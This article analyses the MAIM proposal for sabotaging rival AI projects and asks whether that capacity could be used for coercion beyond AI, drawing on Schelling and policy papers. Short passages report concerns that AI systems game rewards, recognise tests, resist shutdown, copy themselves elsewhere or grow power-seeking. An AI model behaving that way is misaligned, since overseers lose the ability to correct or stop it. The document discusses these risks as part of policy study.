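# Capabilities to Disable Rival AI Projects as a General Instrument of Coercion

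## Sabotage as a means of stopping rival AI projects

Sabotage of rival AI projects is a proposed national security policy in which one state disrupts, or threatens to disrupt, another's most advanced AI work by hacking its data centers, recruiting its employees or, at the extreme, bombing its buildings. Advocates want to keep any single country from reaching superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) alone. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

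A state that wants to make such threats needs people, access to networks, software tools, intelligence about the rival's work and, as a last resort, missiles or drones. Together these make up its disabling capacity. Most of the debate over MAIM is about whether that capacity could stop an AI project. Few authors directly address what else the state could do with it, such as threatening a power grid, or threatening the rival's AI data centers in a trade dispute. Much of any answer therefore has to be inferred from work written for other purposes.

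### Why states might fear a rival's superintelligence

One military fear is that AI could give a rival a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which one state can overpower all the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces this fear to the prospect of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster, so that a small lead could quickly widen. Some analysts worry about AI that could locate an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through, because either would cancel the adversary's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, cited in the same paper, thinks countermeasures could thwart such schemes even if a superintelligence were behind them. *Superpowers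 and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that even a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level across most tasks) would still have to convert it into wealth and weapons, and might fail. But a government can act on a fear that turns out to be wrong. States have gone to war before to prevent a rival from pulling decisively ahead, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and unjustified worry about a first strike could still make them quick to attack.

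The other fear is loss of control, which applies whoever wins. Developers train AI systems with rewards that stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward, sometimes by knowingly breaking rules. Developers can see what a system does far better than why it does it, so good behaviour in training may not continue in the outside world. The leading systems can also often tell when they are being tested. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a strong reason to prevent a shutdown, because a shutdown would thwart almost any goal. It might copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the only chance to stop it would come before it reached superintelligence. They also cite a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging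 by 2043. A foreign government could suffer from an accident in a laboratory over which it has no authority. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that both fears give states a motive to interfere early, because a rival's superintelligence would endanger other states if the rival controlled it and everyone if the rival lost control.

### MAIM and its escalation ladder

The proposal came during a debate about racing to build AGI. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues expected rivals to attack such a project. They define MAIM as a deterrence regime in which rivals respond to "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. The name echoes mutual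 assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed itself. The parallel is loose, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack and kills people on a vast scale. A MAIM attack comes before the AI it aims to prevent has been built and, if it stays at the lower levels of escalation, damages mainly machines and software.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney distinguishes two claims that readers of the proposal had confused. The first is a forecast that threats or acts of sabotage will keep the United States, or whoever leads, from building superintelligence alone. The second is a recommendation that governments try to create and stabilize this standoff, on the grounds that a slow joint approach under mutual threat is safer than a race. Delaney gives the forecast a probability of about 25 percent,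 the product of three guesses: 70 percent that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60 percent that China would then do enough damage to delay American work by six months or more, and 60 percent that the United States would back down.

Even at those odds, a government could build the tools, because it can follow the advice without believing the forecast. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the proposal's short public version in *Time*, calls on the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of adversaries' AI programs. The teams and tools funded by such a policy would still exist if the standoff never formed or later dissolved.

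Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack, and arrange the options on an escalation ladder, an ordered list of increasingly severe hostile acts. The bottom rung is espionage, in which intelligence services learn what a rival is building, where, and how far it has got. Espionage does no damage itself, but every higher rung depends on this knowledge. The second rung is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work, so that the finished system performs poorly and its makers may not know why. The third is an overt cyberattack, which openly disrupts the data center or the services that keep it running. The next rung is kinetic attack, meaning physical force such as a missile or drone strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that the proposal carefully keeps kinetic attack as a last resort, but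 they also warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the whole arrangement would depend on the threat of missiles.

The highest level is broader hostilities, in which a state climbs the existing escalation ladders between great powers or threatens assets that have nothing to do with AI. The demand is still that the rival give up its AI project, but the harm falls elsewhere, so the proposal already includes one kind of wider use, though only in dire circumstances. Measures at lower levels can also cause harm beyond AI projects. Delaney's account of the proposal counts energy infrastructure among the possible targets of kinetic strikes, and a power station that supplies a data center may also supply a city. Delaney's own list of possible attacks extends to assassinating leading researchers, nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and a high-altitude nuclear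 detonation, which would destroy electronics of every sort across much of a continent.

People in Washington now openly discuss the more forceful options. In August 2026, CNAS recommended that American policymakers use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they might intervene to stop a Chinese AGI effort. The news site Futurism covered the report under a headline about military strikes on Chinese data centers (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). A scenario exercise falls far short of a decision to strike. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but they allow that evidence of an ongoing intelligence explosion could change the calculation.

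### Coercion: Schelling's terms

Whether a capacity like this could serve other ends is a question about threats in general, and the standard vocabulary for it comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). Its first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force from coercion. Brute force gets its result whatever the other side wants, while coercion works through the other side's choices. A driver who edges into a busy junction, for example, is counting on the other drivers to yield because they care about their cars. The same instrument can often be used either way, depending on the intent. A cyberattack that ruins the months of computation behind a new AI model, and so removes the danger for a year, is brute force, but holding the same attack in reserve and letting the victim know is coercion.

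Coercion includes deterrence, which tries to keep someone from starting something, and compellence, a word Schelling coined for trying to make someone act or stop what he is doing. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020), a guide to Schelling's ideas for military readers, illustrates deterrence with a homeowner who installs an alarm, puts up a sign announcing it, and then only has to wait. Schelling's chapter "The Art of Commitment" gives an example of compellence in which landlords turn off the water and electricity, rather than use their fists, to get a tenant to leave. Unlike the homeowner, the landlord has to make the first move and keep the pressure on. Compellence also needs a deadline, since otherwise the victim can always put off complying. The demand must state how much compliance is enough, because "go back" is less clear than "stop where you are."

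Schelling adds that a threat meant to stop something already in progress is much like compellence. This applies to MAIM because companies in several countries are already building ever more capable systems, and no agreed line separates a tolerable project from a forbidden one. A government that threatens a project under way is therefore closer to compelling than deterring, even if it calls its policy deterrence. Compellence is harder than deterrence, and Biddle cites a review of five empirical studies by the political scientist Alexander Downes, who found that it succeeds only about 35 percent of the time.

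Biddle also distinguishes two ways to deter. Denial persuades the other side that the act will fail, and punishment persuades it that the resulting harm will outweigh the gain. A lock deters a bicycle thief by denial, and the prospect of a fine deters by punishment. On these definitions (the application to MAIM is an inference), a threat to wreck a race for superintelligence is mainly denial, because the racing state would spend its money and get no superintelligence. A threat to black out that state's ports if it races is punishment. Denial has to target the forbidden activity, while punishment can target anything the victim values. Wrecking a data center is therefore denial when the demand is to stop pursuing superintelligence, but only punishment when the dispute is over fishing rights.

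Every threat also needs an assurance, the promise that the harm will not follow if the victim complies. Schelling's example is a library that offers to forgive borrowers who return their overdue books, since someone who expects to be fined regardless has little reason to return them. With deterrence, the victim can see over time that the assurance holds, because he stays put and nothing happens to him. With compellence, he has to take it more or less on faith. If he is told to move back a mile, he will wonder whether he will then be told to move back another. A government that halted its AI project under threat would have the same worry, because the intruders in its networks could stay there after it complied and make a different demand.

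### Three forms of wider use

Schelling's first chapter gives a reason to take that worry seriously. He calls the power to hurt "potentially more versatile" than the ability to get things done by force, because force can accomplish only what needs no cooperation, while a threat might induce a victim to do anything he is able to do. Schelling was writing about military power in general. If the same holds for AI, a state with a tool that can only break data centers might be able to obtain many other things by threatening to use it.

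Schelling's second chapter partly supports the opposite view. He writes that a deterrent threat usually has a built-in connection between the harm and the thing forbidden, as when a tripwire marks the ground that nobody may enter. "Race for superintelligence and we will break the project" has that connection, but "Lift your tariffs or we will break the project" does not, so the victim must work out from words alone what would satisfy the threatener and whether the demands will end there.

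Wider use can thus mean a change of target, a change of demand, or both:

| | The demand concerns AI | The demand concerns something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The threat is to AI projects** | MAIM as proposed: stop racing or lose the project | Same targets, other demands: lift the tariffs or lose the data centers |
| **The threat is to other assets** | Other targets, AI-related demands: stop racing or lose the power grid | Other targets, other demands: lift the tariffs or lose the power grid |

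The tools that could stop rival AI projects would also be enough to threaten those projects in support of other demands. The force of such a threat would depend on how much the victim stands to lose, which is probably growing. Delaney observes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, and gives this as a reason an attack on it might look more escalatory than the attacker intended. Those ties would also make threats against data centers more coercive.

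The top rung of MAIM is threatening other assets to get an AI project stopped. This works only if tools and access built for use against AI projects also work against other targets. States can apply this sort of pressure without any disabling capacity, and Delaney mentions sanctions, export controls and proxy wars.

If neither the target nor the demand involves AI, the threat is ordinary coercion between states. The great powers had hackers and missiles long before anyone proposed MAIM, so the question is how much a build-up justified by superintelligence would add to the capabilities they already have.

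Opinion on the capacity to disable rival AI projects falls into three positions. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, treat it as defensive. They argue that states would use it against AI projects they saw as imminent threats to their survival, and that stabilizing measures could make the resulting deterrence orderly. Others fear that the capacity would concentrate power, because an actor able to shut down everyone else's AI could also coerce them on matters unrelated to AI. Sceptics expect threats to disable AI projects to be a poor means of coercion whatever the demand, partly because states cannot easily observe how close their rivals are to superintelligence, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues.

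## The case that the capacity is defensive

Hendrycks and Khoja wrote their September 2025 essay to answer critics who thought that MAIM would fail or start wars. They do not discuss demands unrelated to AI, such as those over tariffs. Their defence of sabotage is still relevant to such demands, because they see the bid for superintelligence as the danger and the ability to stop it as protection against domination. If they are right, states need that ability even though it could be abused, and anyone worried about its abuse has to weigh that risk against the danger of not having it.

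### Self-defence or coercion

Hendrycks and Khoja start from the premise that states can bear most military disadvantages but not a rival's decisive strategic advantage, and that promises would not ease their fear of it. They give the example that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary published in the same month as the MAIM proposal, calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression." They argue that the state pursuing total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while a rival that threatens to sabotage the project is trying to preserve some balance of power. They call such a threat a proportionate response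 to a bid for complete power.

Both sides can be right in Schelling's terms, because deterrence is a form of coercion no matter who practises it, and a state can act unilaterally in its own defence. The reply therefore adds a justification but does not refute RAND's description. (Whether sabotage would legally count as self-defence is a separate question.) The justification covers only threats against a bid for complete power. It would not make it legitimate for a government to threaten data centers over fishing rights, though the government could carry out that threat just as easily.

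Proponents' scepticism about promises also weakens their own case. If Russia cannot trust an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully, it has little reason to trust an American promise to use sabotage tools only against superintelligence. Proponents could fairly answer that breaking the second promise would do less harm, since a state can survive the loss of some data centers.

Much then depends on what counts as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest line is an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research that could set off an intelligence explosion. But they also write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, which means most of these companies plan to cross that line. *Refining MAIM*, a critique by David Abecassis of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called MAIM's red lines unclear and impossible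 to monitor. Abecassis also warned that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that better transparency would let states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. Earlier lines would also cover more research that threatens nobody.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept some vagueness in the threshold. They point out that courts work with words like "reasonable", and that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying the exact threshold. No rival has tried to find it. They concede that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a threshold, and they expect talks between governments to clarify the rest. A vague threshold may well deter rivals, but it leaves the threatening state to judge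 when one has crossed it. A government seeking leverage in another dispute could claim, when it was convenient, that a rival had begun a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider that possibility.

### A balance among several powers

The proponents' best answer to the worry about wider use is that a few governments able to disable one another's data centers seem less dangerous than a leading state that nobody can stop, even if those governments sometimes use the threat for the wrong reasons. In a March 2025 podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks described the rival strategy, an American Manhattan Project. The United States would increase its lead, build superintelligence, and then "get to tell all the other countries what to do." A state in that position could dictate tariffs, borders and anything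 else.

Hendrycks expects that states under such a balance would keep competing in robotics, AI chips and drones, and would give up only the attempt to reach superintelligence first.

The comparison is persuasive if a monopoly really is the alternative. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that one state could get so far ahead, because the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a gap of months into an unbridgeable one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and that many of its advantages will take years to become tangible because people will still have to validate scientific discoveries and manufacture goods. If Mazarr is right, no single moment offers absolute hegemony,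 and the proponents can no longer argue that occasional abuse of the capacity is tolerable compared with a monopoly.

A balance also requires that each side can hurt the other. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable to each other." If one state could protect its own data centers and still wreck everyone else's, it would hold part of the unchecked power that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Mazarr raises the related problem that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone hit it could block its rival's attack, which would nullify the threat.

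### Attacks in an unstructured race

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that attacks are likely with or without MAIM. Rehman and colleagues had warned that poor intelligence could lead states to strike too early, and an article in AI Frontiers had warned that a state might mistake normal activity for a threat and carry out needless sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but blame them on the race, because a government that cannot see what its rival is doing will be tempted to act early whatever doctrine it follows. They suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models. In their view, MAIM adds warnings, intermediate steps and talks to what would otherwise be "unstructured preemption."

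Research on the race gives them some support. Rendall and colleagues, who are not defending MAIM, think an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate to war.

The RAND critics predict, in a passage Mazarr quotes from their original commentary, that MAIM would make each side watch the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr adds that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, because peace between the nuclear powers depended on neither being able to disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM's whole policy is to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja openly call MAIM preemption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. They argue that it needs neither retaliation nor even attribution, since the prospect of sabotage can deter even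 if no one can prove who did it.

Mazarr's most damaging observation is that American officials currently assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If neither government is contemplating preemption, MAIM would introduce the danger it is meant to control. But CNAS's call to rehearse an intervention against a Chinese project is a sign that this could change, and Mazarr concedes that a single sharp threshold would change it.

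As an alternative to both MAIM and an unstructured race, Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, while both hide, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient; Mueller also co-wrote the RAND critique. Resilience would limit wider coercive use too, because threatening a data center that can ride out an attack gives little leverage in any dispute. MAIM's proponents object that serious protection would take years and slow down whoever attempted it, and that a secretive, heavily fortified race would invite panic. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust between the two countries for promises alone to solve the problem.

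### Measures to keep sabotage limited

MAIM's proponents offer several measures to keep it from escalating into general conflict. They designed these measures to prevent accidents and overreaction, and only some would also restrain a government that wanted to use its capacity for other ends.

The escalation ladder is one of these measures, if rivals know about it. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to signal which conduct would bring more severe sabotage, and to tie AI disruption formally to concrete national security interests. Early, mild interventions would then serve as warnings, and the rival could change course before anything worse happened. A published ladder would also discourage states from using sabotage in other disputes, because an attack over tariffs, for example, would visibly fall outside it. But a state can't be held to its public commitment if nobody can trace the sabotage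 to it, and the MAIM proposal accepts untraceable sabotage.

Placing data centers in remote areas is meant to protect people from the effects of sabotage. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks explains that a state can stop a data center by disabling the power plant beside it, which becomes much more provocative if the same plant supplies a city. The idea is modeled on the nuclear doctrine of "city avoidance", under which the powers aimed at each other's military bases instead of each other's populations. But because remote sites would make sabotage less harmful, they would also make the threat easier to carry out. A government that would hesitate to black out a city over a trade dispute might have fewer scruples about disabling a remote data center.

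Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses of AI, and to spare data centers that only run ordinary consumer services. This would do more than the other measures to keep the capacity from being used for unrelated demands. A coercer making such demands would want to threaten whatever the victim's economy relies on, which for AI means the services people and firms use every day. If states kept those services off limits, threats against AI would be much less useful outside the dispute over superintelligence.

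To spare them, however, an attacker has to know which buildings do what, and inspection is partly meant to provide that information. Hendrycks and Khoja mention technical checks on where AI chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers, which they hope would eventually supplement spying and sabotage as the basis of deterrence. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent in which rivals gave up some secrecy and let each other observe their territory. A joint off-switch would go further than inspection by giving several parties the means to stop a project. Inspection would make mistaken attacks less likely, but each side would also learn where its rival's most valuable machines are.

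Of the proposed measures, the advice against hardening fits worst with a purely defensive reading. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI development in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This makes sense within MAIM, because rivals cannot deter a project they cannot sabotage. But an attacker can sabotage a vulnerable data center in support of any demand, not only a defensive one.

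### Demands for transparency

States might not volunteer for inspection. In the original proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of a maiming attack gives states "leverage to demand transparency." In Schelling's terms this is compellence, since the rival would have to open its buildings to foreigners. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise expect that reluctant states could be "pressured through deterrence into stabilizing win-win arrangements." Although they call this deterrence, it is also compellence, because the states would be signing agreements under threat.

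Hendrycks and Khoja's answer to another RAND objection also supports the defensive case. Rehman and colleagues had argued that halting an AI project is about as bad for a state as having it destroyed, because it loses the program either way, so even a credible threat might not persuade it to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would be useful even if the state continued. Other states could gradually increase pressure to show their discomfort and steer the rival away from the riskiest methods. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it would rather spend on research. If it still continued, it would have revealed its intentions, and other states could justify what they call "sober next steps."

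So the proponents themselves expect one threat to yield several concessions, including a change of research method, an inspection regime and a treaty. All of these fall within MAIM as proposed, and all concern AI, so the demands are connected to the threatened harm in a way that a demand over tariffs would not be. The proponents' plans therefore show that states could use the capacity to extract positive concessions, but not that concessions on unrelated matters would come as easily.

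### Whether the capacity already exists

The remaining defence is that adopting or rejecting MAIM would make little difference to the danger of wider coercion, because states are building the means of sabotage anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja made the point about sabotage in reply to a different objection. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis had questioned whether governments would have the foresight to act against a racing rival, and Hendrycks and Khoja answered that cyber command "does not need much excuse to develop attacks against AI data centers." Such agencies have a mandate to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low.

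Hendrycks and his coauthors make other claims that strengthen the inference. They say that AI data centers are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced AI hardware for months or years. A state that wants to do damage may therefore not need many new tools. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks also says that taking down an American power grid would not be especially difficult for China. If he is right, China has had a far more frightening instrument of coercion for some time.

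But an agency's mandate to develop attacks is weaker evidence of a capability than attacks it has already developed. Hendrycks and Khoja give no example of an agency preparing to attack an AI data center, and an agency that needs little excuse to develop such an attack may not yet have done so.

The larger difficulty is that the proponents ask for more capacity. In the same interview Hendrycks repeats the *Time* article's call for more surveillance and cyberattack capability, and says that preparing attacks against data centers and the surrounding power plants would make the deterrent more credible. That advice would be pointless if the existing means were enough. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, the fund's director, Varun Krovi, calls the strategy "a call to action" that policymakers must carry out. Delaney's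 distinction between forecast and recommendation applies here. Evidence that agencies already prepare sabotage would support the forecast that states will interfere with each other's projects. The recommendation to enlarge and organize that effort needs a separate defence, because the existence of such preparations does not show that expanding them would be harmless.

MAIM would also make sabotage more acceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to shift until governments can easily justify attacks on AI projects as self-preservation, both to their own citizens and to other countries. A state that sabotages a foreign data center today must expect outrage. If that outrage weakened, the same tools would be easier to use, and a government with other motives could use self-preservation as an excuse.

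Still, the power grids are decent evidence that a dangerous capacity can go unused for years. Hendrycks attributes the restraint to the likelihood that the United States would respond in kind, and to the Chinese and American economies depending on each other too much for either country to gain from wrecking the other's. Those reasons would do little to protect a small country that relies on a handful of data centers and can't retaliate.

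## The case that the capacity would concentrate power

Hendrycks and Khoja assume that several states could sabotage one another's AI projects. The case against the capacity is strongest if instead one state or alliance can stop everyone else's projects while protecting its own.

Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest account of this danger in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), although he wants governments to be able to slow AI down. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that humanity may not survive without capability restraint, meaning deliberate efforts to slow, steer or stop the development of more powerful AI. Restraint gives safety researchers more time. But his most salient worry about it is that it could concentrate power in dangerous ways.

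### Restraint imposed by one country

Some forms of restraint give nobody power over anyone else. A company can drop out of the race, or use up its lead by spending time on safety. Carlsmith is fairly relaxed about national regulation too. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve or forbid projects without owning an AI system. He worries much more about restraint that depends on merging all advanced development into a single project, or on one government gaining overwhelming military supremacy, perhaps with AI's help, and using it to enforce the rules. This worries him even when a democratic country or coalition would hold the power.

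AI could do some of the enforcing. Earlier in the same series of essays, he listed ways AI labor might help hold back AI development, including monitoring on chips, inspections that protect privacy, and "offensive cyber techniques for shutting down dangerous projects." The most extreme was direct military enforcement, with AI working for the armed forces involved. In a note, he called this one of the scariest applications and urged special caution. A government with everything on the list would have some tools with few uses outside AI, such as the chip monitors, but also an AI-assisted military that it could use for almost anything.

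Carlsmith cites two 2024 proposals that show how one country or coalition might come to impose restraint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a coalition of democracies that would take the lead in powerful AI, block or delay its adversaries' access to chips, and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would also share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries in exchange for their support. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that once the United States was clearly going to win the race, it should offer China and others a deal. They would accept rules on safety and non-proliferation, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs.

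Carlsmith points out that the regime Amodei described could enforce safety rules, although safety was not Amodei's main subject. One can infer that it could enforce other rules too. Amodei's coalition would ask countries to support its strategy, which is a much broader demand than stopping a particular AI project. And a promise not to interfere has value only if the state making it could interfere.

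### From stopping projects to licensing them

Carlsmith thinks a workable regime would have to approve safe projects as well as stop dangerous ones. Within one country this is fairly simple. Companies keep competing, and before each risky step a company gives the regulator a safety case, a documented argument that the step is safe. The regulator has no AI project of its own and keeps the company's secrets.

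The arrangement fails between rival states because they have no referee that both trust. If the United States showed its methods to an international body, it would assume that some of the staff were working for China and that the methods would leak. The leaks would help any secret projects and reduce the time gained through restraint. A dominant country could avoid much of this problem by imposing restraint on its adversaries and giving them no part in the approval process, but Carlsmith notes that this would centralize power further.

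In that case the country deciding who may proceed would also be the leading competitor. Carlsmith does not describe how it might exploit this position, but it could use permits as leverage. It could delay an application, attach conditions, or treat its friends more leniently, all without attacking anything, whereas a state that can only wreck projects has to make a new threat whenever it wants something. If economies came to depend on advanced AI, governments might concede a good deal on trade or foreign policy to keep their permits.

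The enforcer would also have to watch more and more activity, because AI developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, since a tenfold gap is about 3.3 halvings. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

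An enforcer that started with the largest data centers would later have to police smaller ones, and eventually the research itself. Research is far harder to police because people working on better algorithms do not need such conspicuous buildings. To be highly confident that nobody in the world was doing such work in secret, the enforcer would need a surveillance apparatus that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary in itself." He thinks controls on computing power alone could hold for at least a few years, so a government could begin without that apparatus. But as those controls became less effective, the government would be under pressure to build it or give up. A surveillance system able to find a small research team in a foreign country could also find that country's dissidents or read its negotiating instructions before a trade conference.

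### An American project to control AI worldwide

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), two researchers at MIRI, the non-profit where Abecassis works, consider four possible responses to advanced AI. One is a US National Project, in which the American government takes growing control of AI companies at home, hinders foreign ones, and races to build superintelligence. They consider this extremely dangerous and do not endorse it. If the project worked and the superintelligence did what its developers intended, the United States could gain a decisive strategic advantage and then "quash any competing AI projects and potentially force other nations to submit" to an American-led regime.

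In the scenario, the United States first becomes dominant and then uses its dominance to shut down its rivals' AI projects. This does not show that a state could start with sabotage tools and use them to become dominant.

The capacity could still plausibly concentrate power. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a racing state as having two priorities, slowing its competitors and refusing to slow itself. A state that repeatedly damaged its rivals' projects while continuing its own would widen its lead, and it could describe each attack as a safety measure. MAIM is supposed to rule this out by making everyone vulnerable, but if only one side can attack effectively, it can use sabotage to win the race.

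Barnett and Scher also rate each scenario for the risk of "bad lock-in", in which harmful conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship, become permanent. Their ratings for lock-in and war are:

| Scenario | Risk of bad lock-in | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Joint off-switch, followed by a halt | Medium | Low |
| US National Project | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as in 2025 | Medium | Medium |
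| Threat of sabotage, similar to MAIM | Medium | High |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgments, based on general descriptions of the scenarios. The ratings support the fear of a single dominant country, but not the stronger claim that mutual threats of sabotage would concentrate power more than light regulation would, since both get the same rating. Even the joint off-switch gets a medium rating. Barnett and Scher want governments to build one, but they admit that someone could abuse it for authoritarian ends. They think careful design and enforcement by many countries could reduce that risk.

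The off-switch and the National Project would also use many of the same tools. Both would benefit from export controls, protection against the theft of AI models, and better intelligence about other countries' AI. When Barnett and Scher ask how the American government could prohibit projects that refused to join its own, they point to their measures for a temporary pause, many of which they regard as parts of an off-switch. They see some hope in this overlap, because a National Project that recognized its own danger could switch to designing the technology for a halt. But a government could also help build an off-switch and then leave the agreement with the expertise and some of the tools.

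### Fear of whoever holds the capacity

A plan to stop everyone else's AI could cause trouble long before anyone could carry it out. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) made this argument about companies in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He was answering people who thought the first team to build safe AGI should use it to shut down all other AGI projects by force. They called this a "pivotal act", a single action that would drastically improve humanity's chances. The methods Critch had in mind include hacking, physically destroying hardware, and running media campaigns to get competitors closed down by law. A team might also demonstrate its power and bargain with competitors to shut down "or else", which is compellence in Schelling's sense.

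Critch expects such a team to attract people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would stop cooperating with it, and its members would start to distrust one another as it grew. Competitors would learn of the plan, partly from departing staff, and would fear for their property and even their physical safety. They would race harder and take more risks. If the team obtained a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defence.

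The comparison with companies is weaker for governments because they already live with rivals who could destroy them, and because under MAIM the threat would be mutual. But Critch's argument suggests one way the capacity could acquire a wider purpose without anyone planning it. If a state prepares to disable every other country's AI, those countries may come to treat it as an enemy and arm against it. The state would then have a security problem that goes well beyond AI, and its sabotage teams would be an obvious means of dealing with it.

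Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet or if "an irresponsible nation" were developing AGI unsafely. But he objects to AGI developers planning and building those tools themselves. He thinks they could instead show neutral outsiders what their systems can do and let the outsiders help with regulation. He therefore opposes letting a competitor hold the capacity, which is also the arrangement that worries Carlsmith most.

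In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the possibility that AI systems themselves could end up with the power instead. Under a deterrence regime, a country's best means of holding back a rival may be its own most advanced AI. Its government would want systems that strongly favour it, watch the rival for signs of racing, and push back by any means that do not risk escalation. Developers would have a reason to encourage power-seeking in these systems, which would make humans more likely to lose control of them.

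The two philosophers are unsure how much deterrence would add to this danger, since countries would train AI to serve their own interests anyway, and deterrence might also buy time to make AI safer. They leave to future research whether MAIM would concentrate power enough to help a small group take over with AI. As long as such systems stayed under control, though, they would be useful to a government in almost any dispute. An AI system trained to monitor a foreign state and obstruct it by every means short of war would need little retraining to move from a dispute over data centers to one over sanctions.

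### Wider aims in the MAIM debate

Hendrycks and colleagues list a cyberweapon that could strike all of an adversary's critical infrastructure among the ways advanced AI could let one state dominate the others. Later in the same paper, they urge states to build a larger arsenal of cyberattacks against AI projects.

This is consistent, since the arsenal is supposed to keep anyone from getting the weapon. The two also differ greatly in scale, because a state that can break into several data centers can't necessarily shut down a country. But both require people who are good at getting into well-defended networks, and the top rung of the MAIM ladder already extends beyond AI. A rival that detected the build-up would struggle to tell how far it was meant to go. It would probably assume the worst, for the same reason that Russia would not trust American promises about superintelligence.

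A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, who had also published a longer response to the strategy, has gone further and proposed a new demand. In a comment on the newsletter, the reader objected to the suggestion of taxes to support workers displaced by AI, arguing that countries without such taxes would outcompete those with them. The reader concluded that support for displaced workers "will need to be backed by MAIM." The comment is brief, but it probably means that a country refusing to tax and redistribute would put its AI projects at risk.

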